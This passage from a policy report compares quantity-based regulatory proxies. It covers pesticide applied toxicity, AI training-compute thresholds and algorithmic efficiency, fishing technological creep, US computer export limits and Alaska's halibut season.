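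Schulz, Bub and colleagues (2021), in *Applied pesticide toxicity shifts toward plants and invertebrates, even in GM crops*, therefore calculated a separate total for each of eight groups of species. They call it total applied toxicity:

total applied toxicity = sum, over all pesticides, of (amount applied / toxicity threshold)

Applied toxicity is the mass of a pesticide applied divided by its toxicity threshold. More toxic substances have lower thresholds, so each tonne of them counts for more. Suppose farmers replace 1,000 tonnes of a pesticide whose threshold is 10 with 100 tonnes of one whose threshold is 0.1. The mass they apply falls by 90%, but the applied toxicity rises from 100 to 1,000.

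Something similar happened in the United States, though less dramatically. Schulz and colleagues studied 381 pesticides over 25 years. Bub, who worked on the study, reports that the weight of insecticides applied fell from 1992 to 2016. But their toxicity to pollinators and to aquatic invertebrates, such as crustaceans, stayed level until about 2004 and then rose. EcoWatch reports that this toxicity doubled between 2005 and 2015.

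Farmers switched from organophosphates, an older family of insecticides that they applied in large amounts, to pyrethroids and neonicotinoids, two newer families that work in much smaller doses. Pyrethroids are especially toxic to aquatic invertebrates, and neonicotinoids to bees.

Weight was a good proxy for toxicity to some of the other species. The applied toxicity to mammals and birds fell in proportion to the weight of the insecticides responsible, and toxicity to land plants rose in proportion to the weight of certain herbicides. An official who relied on tonnage would have drawn the right conclusion about birds but the wrong one about bees.

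Bub found a similar problem in Germany, where farmers apply about 30,000 tonnes of pesticides a year. The combined toxicity of these pesticides to fish tripled as farmers used more pyrethroids, though people there often assume that the risk is falling because the weight is.

The trend extends beyond rich countries. *Increasing applied pesticide toxicity trends counteract the global reduction target* (Wolfram, Bussen and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to cover 625 pesticides worldwide between 2013 and 2019. Its data come from 65 countries with 79.4% of the world's cropland, according to Science Media Centre España's *The use, toxicity and ecological harm of pesticides are increasing* (2026). Applied toxicity rose for six of the eight groups of species. For insects and other land arthropods, it rose by 42.9%, as the Natural History Museum reports in *Nature under threat from rapidly rising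 pesticide use*. The trend probably continued after 2019 because global pesticide use has grown, according to *Pesticide Toxicity is Rising* from RPTU, the university where several of the researchers work.

These figures measure how much toxicity farmers put on their fields. They don't measure how much of it reached a stream or a beehive, or how many animals died, so in this report's terms they measure hazard, not risk.

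### Attempts to weight the kilograms

The EU's official Harmonised Risk Indicator 1 weights pesticides by hazard, but only roughly. It multiplies the kilograms of each substance sold by 1, 8, 16 or 64, depending on the substance's legal status. Low-risk substances get a weight of 1, banned substances 64, and most approved substances 8, however toxic they are. Substances' toxicity to fish differs by a factor of millions, so weights from 1 to 64 can reflect little of that difference. Bub describes the indicator as "mostly mass-based".

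The indicator can also show a fall in risk when the pesticides sold are just as toxic as before, because when the EU bans a substance, the substance's weight rises from 8 to 64 for past years as well. Suppose a country sells 900 tonnes of ordinary pesticides and 100 tonnes of one that the EU then bans. The indicator for that year is 8,000 before the ban, and officials recalculate it as 13,600 afterwards. If farmers replace the banned product with 100 tonnes of an approved one that is just as toxic, the indicator for the new year is 8,000, and the country can report that risk fell by 41%.

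Denmark has gone further and taxed pesticides by hazard. Since 2013, the tax has depended largely on a load score, which adds up points for a product's danger to human health, its persistence and spread in the environment, and its toxicity to wildlife. This tracks harm much more closely than a tax on kilograms. But because the tax relies on a single number, someone has to decide how to weigh danger to farm workers against danger to bees, and a good score on one can offset a bad score on the other. Many Danish farmers also stockpiled pesticides before the tax began, which made the first few years of sales figures hard to interpret.

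Governments agreed at the UN biodiversity conference COP15 to halve the risk from pesticides by 2030. In 2025 they adopted an indicator based on total applied toxicity, according to Sandín (2026), a pesticide researcher in Spain. On current trends, only Chile would meet the target. The indicator avoids Denmark's problem by measuring each group of species separately, but it can then show progress for birds and failure for bees in the same year, and governments have to decide how to interpret that.

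The total also depends heavily on the laboratory thresholds. Bub found that a few highly toxic substances, often ones that farmers use in small amounts, account for most of the total, so an error in one threshold could change the result for a whole country. American and European regulators set different thresholds for the same substance, which is one reason the substances that contribute most differ between the United States and Germany.

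### Two AI models with the same training compute

The 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues that produced the scaling law described earlier also compared two DeepMind language models trained with nearly equal compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. A law based on training compute would have treated them alike, but Gopher scored 60% on a broad multiple-choice test and Chinchilla scored almost 68%.

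Developers have since learned to balance model size and data, but large differences remain, such as the 41-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made this a central objection to the AI laws. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

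This last point is weaker against training compute than it looks, because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train, as the 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's sample did. When a small model beats a large one, that shows parameter count is a poor proxy. It is evidence against using training compute as a proxy only if the small model was also trained with less compute.

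Hooker also observed that in July 2024 no model in use met the criteria in President Biden's executive order. She took this as a sign that the order focused on predicted dangers and neglected the harm that existing models were doing. A few models have since passed the order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but her complaint about priorities still applies. Supporters of thresholds would reply that the rule is meant to catch new dangers early.

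### Harm from models that run on a desktop computer

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at the American research institute RAND, tried to measure what the thresholds miss. He collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models, which anyone can download, and averaged six tests for each model. The number of parameters a model needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The scores of Meta's Llama models, which come in several sizes, had converged toward about 45%.

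Puri accepts that such scores can overstate a model's ability, because developers may train it to do well on the tests. His figures also measure model size rather than training compute, which would not have fallen if the developer of the smaller model used ten times as much text. The figures are better evidence that capable models now fit on ordinary machines than that these models fall below a training threshold.

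But most of them escape it. Puri studies only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, well above the 36 trillion used to train the Commission's 600-million-parameter example.

He then asked how much computing power a criminal would need to run such models. He took four kinds of harmful campaign and set the scale of each from real events:

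- fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees of one company, modelled on a 2015 case in which the company lost more than $46 million
- about 100,000 fake nude images, modelled on an app called DeepNude
- phone fraud with a cloned voice that replies in real time
- about 65,000 political posts in two weeks, modelled on a network of automated accounts active around the Brexit referendum

Puri measured the operations a chip performs to generate one image or a piece of text or speech, then multiplied by the number each campaign would need. Because the details are uncertain, he repeated the calculation many times with different settings, then widened the final range tenfold in both directions. Much of the range for every campaign was within the capacity of one Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, or one high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri says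 they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

Computing power is clearly no obstacle to campaigns of this size. It is less certain that small models are good enough to run them, and Puri says nobody has fully proved it. He cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, and as persuasive as many larger models. In other experiments, people could identify fake faces or voices from small models only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

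Other obstacles may matter more. Puri's email campaign assumes that the attacker already controls the company's email accounts, which is probably the hard part.

### Why a lower line would not help much

If small models can do harm, a legislator might want to lower the threshold until it covers them. Puri tested this idea by estimating the compute for five ordinary business and research tasks. The table lists these tasks alongside the political posts. The range for the posts is calculated from Puri's settings, which were 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, from models with 2 to 30 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token.

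| Task | Compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day of email for fraud at a 1,000-person organisation | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Automated political posts, two weeks or more | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Recognising objects from a self-driving car for four hours | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
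| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

The table contradicts Puri's conclusion that every ordinary task needs more compute than any harmful campaign, because the call centre and the email screening both need less than the political posts. The email figure may be too low, though. Puri uses 800,000 tokens, but a thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens would receive 10 million in total. With 10 million, the screening would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same as the smallest version of the political campaign.

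His practical conclusion still holds after the correction. Harmless and harmful uses overlap in the compute they need, and some of the most useful work needs far more than the fraud does. One A100 chip at its peak speed could perform all the operations for the largest version of the political campaign in about half an hour, so a limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaign would first stop a great deal of science and commerce.

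These figures measure inference compute, so they are most relevant to proposals to restrict access to chips or monitor how customers use them. A lower threshold for training compute would have a similar problem for a different reason. At 10²³ FLOP, it would cover hundreds of models, nearly all presumably harmless. The extra reports would do little about the dangerous ones, because people who have downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever its developer reports.

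Weights would not solve this either. An environmental agency can weight a ton of sulphur dioxide by where it was emitted and a kilogram of pesticide by the substance on the label, because it knows both. But a small language model performs the same operations whether it writes a fraudulent email or an honest one. Puri notes that the script for a phone scam may look much like the script for a sales call. Most of the difference in harm comes from how people use the model, and its developer may never learn how they used it.

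### Specialised biological models

Officials knew in advance that each operation might carry more hazard in models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden's executive order set the reporting threshold for these models a thousand times lower than for others, which in effect gave each operation a thousand times the weight. The Treasury's rule on investment in China still does something similar, with a factor of ten.

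This is the same idea as an exchange rate between power stations, but much less evidence supports it. Nobody can calculate the extra harm from adding one operation to a biological model, and Heim and Koessler doubted that a compute threshold suits such models at all.

The later laws mostly leave these models out. California's frontier models and the EU's systemic-risk models are general-purpose by definition, so neither category includes a narrow biological model, however much compute was used to train it. Puri suggests protecting other things an attacker would need, such as sensitive datasets, laboratories and raw materials. These controls would work regardless of model size, but they take money and coordination, and officials would have to work out which materials and data matter most.

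### Leaving smaller harms to other laws

Supporters of thresholds can reply that a threshold is meant as a first filter for general-purpose models that might do harm on a very large scale, and that other laws should deal with fraud, harassment and election interference. Puri considers a version of this reply, that limits on compute at least keep harmful campaigns small. He agrees that this works for some threats, such as swarms of automated drones or mass surveillance, where more computing power means more harm. But he objects that impact doesn't always depend on scale, since the political campaign he modelled was small and, in his view, may have influenced a major vote.

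The reply seems right for fraud. The email fraud in Puri's study cost one company about a twentieth of the $1 billion in damage that California's law uses to define a catastrophe. American companies lost $2.9 billion to this kind of fraud in 2023, but across many separate crimes. Police and banks are better placed to deal with those crimes than an office that reads AI developers' safety plans, so a threshold for catastrophes is not flawed because it misses them. The Acid Rain Program also relied on other rules, since state and local emissions limits still applied to plants that had bought plenty of allowances.

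The reply is weaker for election interference. Much political posting is legal, the people responsible may be abroad, and a court can't rerun the vote, so other law may offer no protection.

It fails for any small model that could help cause a catastrophe, because the thresholds exist to prevent that kind of harm and punishing the user afterwards would be no substitute for prevention. Puri's example is a pathogen that an attacker designs with very little computing power. Nobody has shown that a small model can provide that kind of help, and the attacker would still need a laboratory. If a small model could, the European Commission could designate it only if it were a general-purpose model, and California's Department of Technology could only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

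## When the harm per unit changes over time

A limit that fits the harm when a legislature adopts it can fit badly ten years later, because technology changes what each unit can do and who can get hold of it. A fixed limit becomes too lax if each unit becomes more harmful, and it starts to cover ordinary businesses if activity above it becomes common. Both are happening to the compute thresholds for AI, so people who agree that the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

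### Fishing days that catch more each year

Many fisheries agencies limit the number of boats, or the days each boat may spend at sea. How hard a fleet presses on the fish also depends on what the boats can do:

share of the stock caught ≈ catchability × days fished by all boats

Catchability is the share of the stock that one boat takes in one day. The agency limits the number of fishing days, while owners raise catchability with stronger engines, better nets, satellite navigation and sonar. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep.

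In 2019 Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly, of the University of British Columbia, estimated how fast it happens. Their 51 case studies used data from 1860 to 2011, according to The Ubyssey's *'Technological creep' in fishing technology presents resource management challenge*. On average, a vessel's capacity to catch fish grew by 2% a year, as SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks* reports. Over 20 years this compounds to

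1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

A fleet that fishes the same number of days can therefore take 49% more from the same stock. To keep fishing pressure constant, an agency that initially allowed 100 days would have to cut the allowance to 67 by the end. Another review, *Technological development in fisheries management*, estimates that catchability grows by 3.2% a year. At that rate, catchability would rise by 88% over 20 years, and the agency would have to cut the allowance to 53 days.

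According to UBC, managers who set the number of days usually ignore the creep. Pauly also blames scientists who run short studies and count only boats or days. Over five years, growth of 2% a year adds up to about 10%, which is easy to miss when catches vary with the weather and the fish.

The creep can also hide the damage it does. Scientists often judge the size of a stock by how much a boat catches in a day. If the catch per day stays level for 20 years while boats improve by 2% a year, the stock has shrunk by a third, but the limit appears from the records to be working. A cap on the tonnage landed doesn't loosen as boats improve, because it limits the catch directly. But an agency needs an estimate of the stock to set that cap, and an estimate based on catch per day will be too high.

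Counting boats is no better. Saving Seafood (2019) reports a study that found the world's fishing fleet roughly doubled between 1950 and 2015, from 1.7 million vessels to 3.7 million, while its total engine power rose almost sixfold, from 25 gigawatts to 145. Engine power does not account for the use of sonar. In most countries, the catch per unit of effort fell to a fifth of its 1950 level.

### Export limits that ordinary computers overtook

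American limits on computer exports diverged from the hazard in the opposite direction. The United States required licences to export powerful computers because foreign governments could use them to design weapons or run military operations. Officials rated each machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

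The table shows how the government raised the level for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. From 1996 until August 2000, military buyers had a lower level.

| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

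The level rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, and most of the increase came in the last two.

Officials chose these levels mainly by looking at what was about to go on sale. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains that the industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The official reason, given in the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), was that wide availability made 28,000 "a realistic and enforceable control level".

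That reasoning was about what officials could control and had little to do with what was dangerous. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the August 2000 change released to civilian buyers. The law required the President to tell Congress about all the military uses and what they meant for national security. GAO found that his report mentioned 22 uses and did not assess the effect of any of them.

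Designers reportedly developed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. A machine that powerful was as useful for designing aircraft in 2002 as it had been when it was rare, so its hazard had not fallen. But a buyer who was refused a licence could by then get the same computing power from a shop, so requiring one avoided much less harm. In the earlier calculation for placing a threshold, the probability of hazard stayed the same while the loss avoided shrank towards zero. This smaller benefit is a good reason to stop requiring the licence, but it doesn't show that the technology has become safe.

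GAO called the system ineffective in December 2000. Buyers could link uncontrolled machines into clusters, and people had already built some of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the new limit. Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was a poor measure of a single machine's performance. The rating depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved to and from memory. Computers with the same rating could differ by a factor of two in real performance.

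The government's next error was raising the limit too early. It justified the 190,000 level by predicting that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel processors in early 2002. When the auditors contacted those companies for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which also told officials that China was an important long-term market for it.

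The Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department replied that clusters had made control impossible anyway, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not perform as well as a single high-performance machine. The government had therefore raised the limit nearly sevenfold in 17 months without settling whether controls still served a purpose.

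Legal delays made the system look worse. Exporters also had to give advance notice of sales above a certain level, and the increase in that level to 28,000 had to wait 180 days after the President reported it to Congress. By the time it took effect on 26 February 2001, President Clinton had already raised the licence level to 85,000. The notice level rose to 85,000 on 20 March, so the 28,000 level lasted about three weeks.

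By then Clinton wanted to end the controls, but the law required him to keep them. Some people defended MTOPS, arguing that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. In December 2005 the countries that coordinate such export controls adopted a different measure, weighted teraflops, which critics dismissed as one more measure of relative speed.

### How much more each operation buys

The computers in the export rules did not become more dangerous per MTOPS. Training compute does become more potent, much as a day's fishing does, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability they obtain per unit of training compute. Researchers usually describe its growth by a factor g, the number of times less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same result:

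compute needed after t years = compute needed at the start / gᵗ

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated g from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so g is 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a similar range of 2 to 6.

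Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, puts scores from many tests on one scale and estimates about 6× per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, found much faster progress, with a median estimate of 16× and a weighted average of 60×. The researcher expected 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

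The EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is nearly three years old. This is how much compute a developer would need after three years to match a model that originally took 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Yearly factor g | Reduction over three years | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 216 | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 16 | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
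| 60 | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the new model falls far below the systemic-risk threshold. At a sixfold rate, it would not even reach the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP of computing costs $7 million. The cost would fall to about $260,000 at the threefold rate and $32,000 at the sixfold rate, even if chip prices stayed the same.

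The last row is hard to believe. A single A100 chip at its peak speed performs 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in less than two days, and it seems very unlikely that anyone could now reproduce the broad abilities of a leading 2023 model with so little computation. A factor of 60 is a poor basis for a forecast over several years, though it may describe some test scores over a short period.

### Why the estimates differ

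Researchers disagree partly because they hold different things constant. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text in two standard collections, so their figure covers improvements in pre-training. An estimate based on test scores also includes gains from what developers do afterwards, such as training a model to reason. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, so a study that counts only training compute will attribute the whole gain to efficiency.

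Critics made this objection in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. They added that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests, and that test questions increasingly leak into training data. All of this would make progress look faster than it is. One reply was that training for reasoning is itself algorithmic progress. That seems fair, but it doesn't address the extra inference compute.

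MIRI's figures also measure a different kind of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to do something a leading model can already do. Frontier progress is the improvement in what leading developers get from their largest runs. Catch-up is likely to be faster, because followers can copy published methods and train on text generated by leading models. The catch-up rate matters more for a threshold because it determines how soon an ability that first appeared above the threshold also appears below it.

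Gains in training efficiency also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer methods at different scales. For small models, trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together made training only about 8 times more efficient than training an LSTM, an older design of neural network. The gains are much bigger at the scale of 2023's models, but 72% of them, measured on a logarithmic scale, come from switching from LSTMs to transformers, the design used in today's language models. Most of the rest comes from the better balance between model size and training data that Chinchilla demonstrated.

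If the total gain were a thousandfold, a 72% share on a logarithmic scale would mean that the transformer alone contributed a factor of about 145. A smooth yearly rate would then be misleading. A threshold might stay accurate for several years and then become obsolete within months of a new design, at a date nobody could have calculated in advance. Gains in fishing have been steadier, at least on average, because boat owners add a better sonar one year and a new engine a few years later.

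Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers another explanation, that most of the progress comes from better training data instead of better algorithms. In that case, efficiency could rise quickly in fields where someone assembles a good dataset and hardly at all in others. A law concerned with cyberattacks or pathogens would need the rate of efficiency gains in those fields, which might differ greatly from an average over general tests.

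The data are also thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the fall in compute directly from individual AI models, without the full statistical model, and gets results ranging from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI thinks the true figure is a factor of several a year, possibly ten or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

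Several estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 or 4 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them, including a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, but questions whether they really agree, since they measure different things. A legislator could reasonably plan for a factor of anywhere from 3 to 10. Even at 3, a threshold loses nine tenths of its original strictness in a little over two years.

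### How many models cross a fixed line

Each training operation is yielding more capability, and developers are also using more of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, as the 195-MTOPS limit covered more and more computers.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They start with the total computing power devoted to AI. One analysis expects it to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, while past data on training suggest 6.3. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one:

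(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They assume that 40% of this computing power will go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The remainder goes to experiments and to running models for users. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training compute. They draw models at random from each size range until its compute runs out. They repeat this 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the division between sizes and the share that goes to the largest run.

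The table gives the median forecast, with the 90% interval in brackets. The two middle columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last column counts only those released in that year.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
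| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column shows how many models would be covered by a frontier-relative threshold, which is set as a fraction of the largest training run to date. The count stays flat because it depends on how developers divide their compute and hardly at all on how much they have. Suppose developers use 10²⁷ FLOP for training in one year and the largest run takes 2 × 10²⁶. If models within a factor of ten of the largest run receive 90% of the total and average 6 × 10²⁵ each, there are 15 of them. The count would still be 15 the next year if every run were five times larger.

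The median forecast is that 48 new models will cross 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, compared with 15 under the frontier-relative threshold. The figure of 165 models is a running total, so it isn't comparable with the 15, which is for a single year. If duties last as long as a model remains on the market, the regulator's list grows under either rule, unless models can leave it when they fall behind the frontier.

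These figures also differ from the number of models that a law would cover. Some of the models counted will be available only in China, and the EU may not treat image generators as general-purpose. But a company that heavily modifies someone else's model may also become a provider, and Kumar and Manning did not count modified versions. Their database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably somewhat low.

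Kumar and Manning tested the method by "forecasting" the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast is sound, but it is weaker evidence than that because they had based the method's assumptions on data from the same period. The 2024 result is a better test because they left that year out of the fitting. The method gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024 and the database showed 24, although they had fixed the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

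Counts made since then are mixed. In April 2025, when the forecast appeared, there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 above 10²⁶. That June, Epoch AI counted more than 30 above 10²⁵, which was in line with the forecast for the end of the year.

Growth above 10²⁶ may have been slower. Crowell & Moring reported only a handful of such models in 2026, while the forecast interval for the end of that year starts at 12. The projection of about 30 by 2027 is also near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. The count may be too low because developers publish less about training than they used to. The forecast may also be too high if companies are using more of their compute to run models rather than train them, a split that Kumar and Manning describe as very uncertain.

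### Lowering the threshold

A threshold meant to catch every model with the abilities that a 10²⁵ FLOP model had in 2023 has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold would be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2026. The current threshold already exempts more than its drafters can have intended. At that rate, a model trained today with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is equivalent to one trained in 2023 with 2.4 × 10²⁶, about five times the compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year. This assumes that efficiency improved equally at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to doubt.

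A falling threshold would soon cover very many developers, many of them universities and small companies. Regulators would struggle even to find them all once a run cost less than a house. American officials faced the same problem when office computers passed the export limits, and they gave up on controlling those computers.

Choosing the rate of the automatic cuts would also be a problem. After three years, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the law assumed a yearly factor of 2, and 4.6 × 10²² FLOP if it assumed 6, a 27-fold difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range that includes both factors.

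Lowering the threshold would also be unjustified if 10²⁵ FLOP was too cautious to begin with. Legislators picked it before anyone knew what such models could do. If years of use and testing show that models of that capability do little serious harm, there is no reason to keep lowering the threshold as the same capability takes less compute to reach.

### Raising the threshold

Another argument for raising the threshold is that a regulator with a fixed staff can properly examine only a limited number of models. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

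On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But the forecast has 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, so the Commission's workload would return to about its original level within roughly two years. Keeping the workload steady would take another tenfold increase about every two years.

Each increase would exempt more capable models. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained in late 2026 with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the higher threshold, would match a 2023 model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 50 times the compute of Gemini Ultra. Raising the threshold therefore has to be justified by evidence that such models are safe enough to exempt, not by a shortage of staff. Kumar and Manning mention hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models as alternatives.

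### Tying the threshold to the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold would make the periodic increases automatic. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months, and the duties then apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. A cutoff of about a third would cover a median of 6 to 8 models a year, and a cutoff of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

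A compute threshold set relative to the frontier suits a regulator who mainly wants to see new abilities when they first appear, since they are most likely to appear in the largest training runs. It also fits the AI Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. But Kumar and Manning point out that its merits depend on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a rival trains a better one.

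Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is covered. If a competitor then completes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold rises to 10²⁶ FLOP, which exempts the company's same run from any duties and could exempt most of the industry.

Supporters could answer that defenders also use the newest models, so an older ability becomes less dangerous once they have better tools for stopping it. That may be true of software flaws, which a strong model can help repair. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take time to produce however good the models are.

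Companies would also lose much of the certainty that makes a numerical threshold attractive. A developer can't always know how much compute a rival has used, because many firms keep that figure secret. The regulator would have to publish the threshold at fixed intervals, as in Kumar and Manning's example, and rely on confidential reports or outside estimates of the largest run's compute.

### Choosing between a formula and a review

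A single threshold cannot both hold capability constant and keep pace with the largest runs. Holding capability constant means dividing the threshold by about 3 each year, while keeping pace with the largest runs means multiplying it by about 5. The two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of about 15 after one year and about 225 after two.

A law could use two thresholds instead. The lower one would stay fixed or fall, and would require only a brief notification. The higher one would move with the frontier, and would require tests and safeguards. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a light duty was worthwhile at a much lower probability of hazard than a heavy one. The lower threshold would still miss models that fell beneath it as methods improved, but officials would learn of many models that the higher one no longer covered.

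Ansari notes that the AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but gives no formula for doing so. The reasons for change that the Act mentions could support moving the threshold up or down. Better algorithms are an argument for lowering it, while more efficient hardware can be an argument for raising it, because more companies can then do large training runs. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing the evidence.

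Regular reviews seem wiser than a formula while estimates of efficiency differ so much, but the American export controls show how reviews can go wrong. Officials revised the limit seven times. In the revisions that GAO examined, they relied on manufacturers' expected sales, which were easy to find out, and neglected the military uses that the law told them to assess. Officials reviewing an AI threshold could make a similar mistake if they only counted the models above it. They would also need to test some of the models just below it, because those models improve unnoticed while the threshold stays the same.

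## When activity moves to what is not counted

Limiting one quantity makes its substitutes more valuable. A boat owner who may fish for only one day will pay more for speed than one who has the whole summer. Officials usually learn how a quantity relates to harm by watching people who have no reason to use less of it, so the relation can stop holding once a law gives them a reason. It can also stop holding without any such motive, if a better method happens to use less of what the law counts.

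### Alaska's halibut season

Before 1995, the managers of the halibut fishery off Alaska set a total catch for the year and enforced it by limiting the length of the season. Any boat could take part, and none had a right to a particular share of the total, so a fish that one crew left in the water was likely to be caught by another. As owners added more boats and more powerful ones, the managers shortened the season, from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing one another in a season of two or three days.

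The fleet would have had to catch fish five times as fast in 1980 as in 1975 to take the same total in the shorter season. Technological creep, at the 2% or 3% a year described earlier, would have raised the catch rate by less than a fifth in that time. Most of the rest of the increase came from new boats and from owners' efforts to catch fish before their competitors did.

The season limit partly worked, since halibut stocks were not overfished even though the fleet regularly exceeded its catch limit. But a day at sea had become a very poor measure of catch. One extra day adds less than 1% to the catch of a 125-day season, but 50% to the catch of a two-day season. The race also did harm that nobody had counted. Crews cut loose gear that went on killing fish. According to CFEC, the Alaskan state agency that licenses commercial fishing, the short "derby-like" openings sometimes caused safety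 problems, particularly for small vessels in bad weather.

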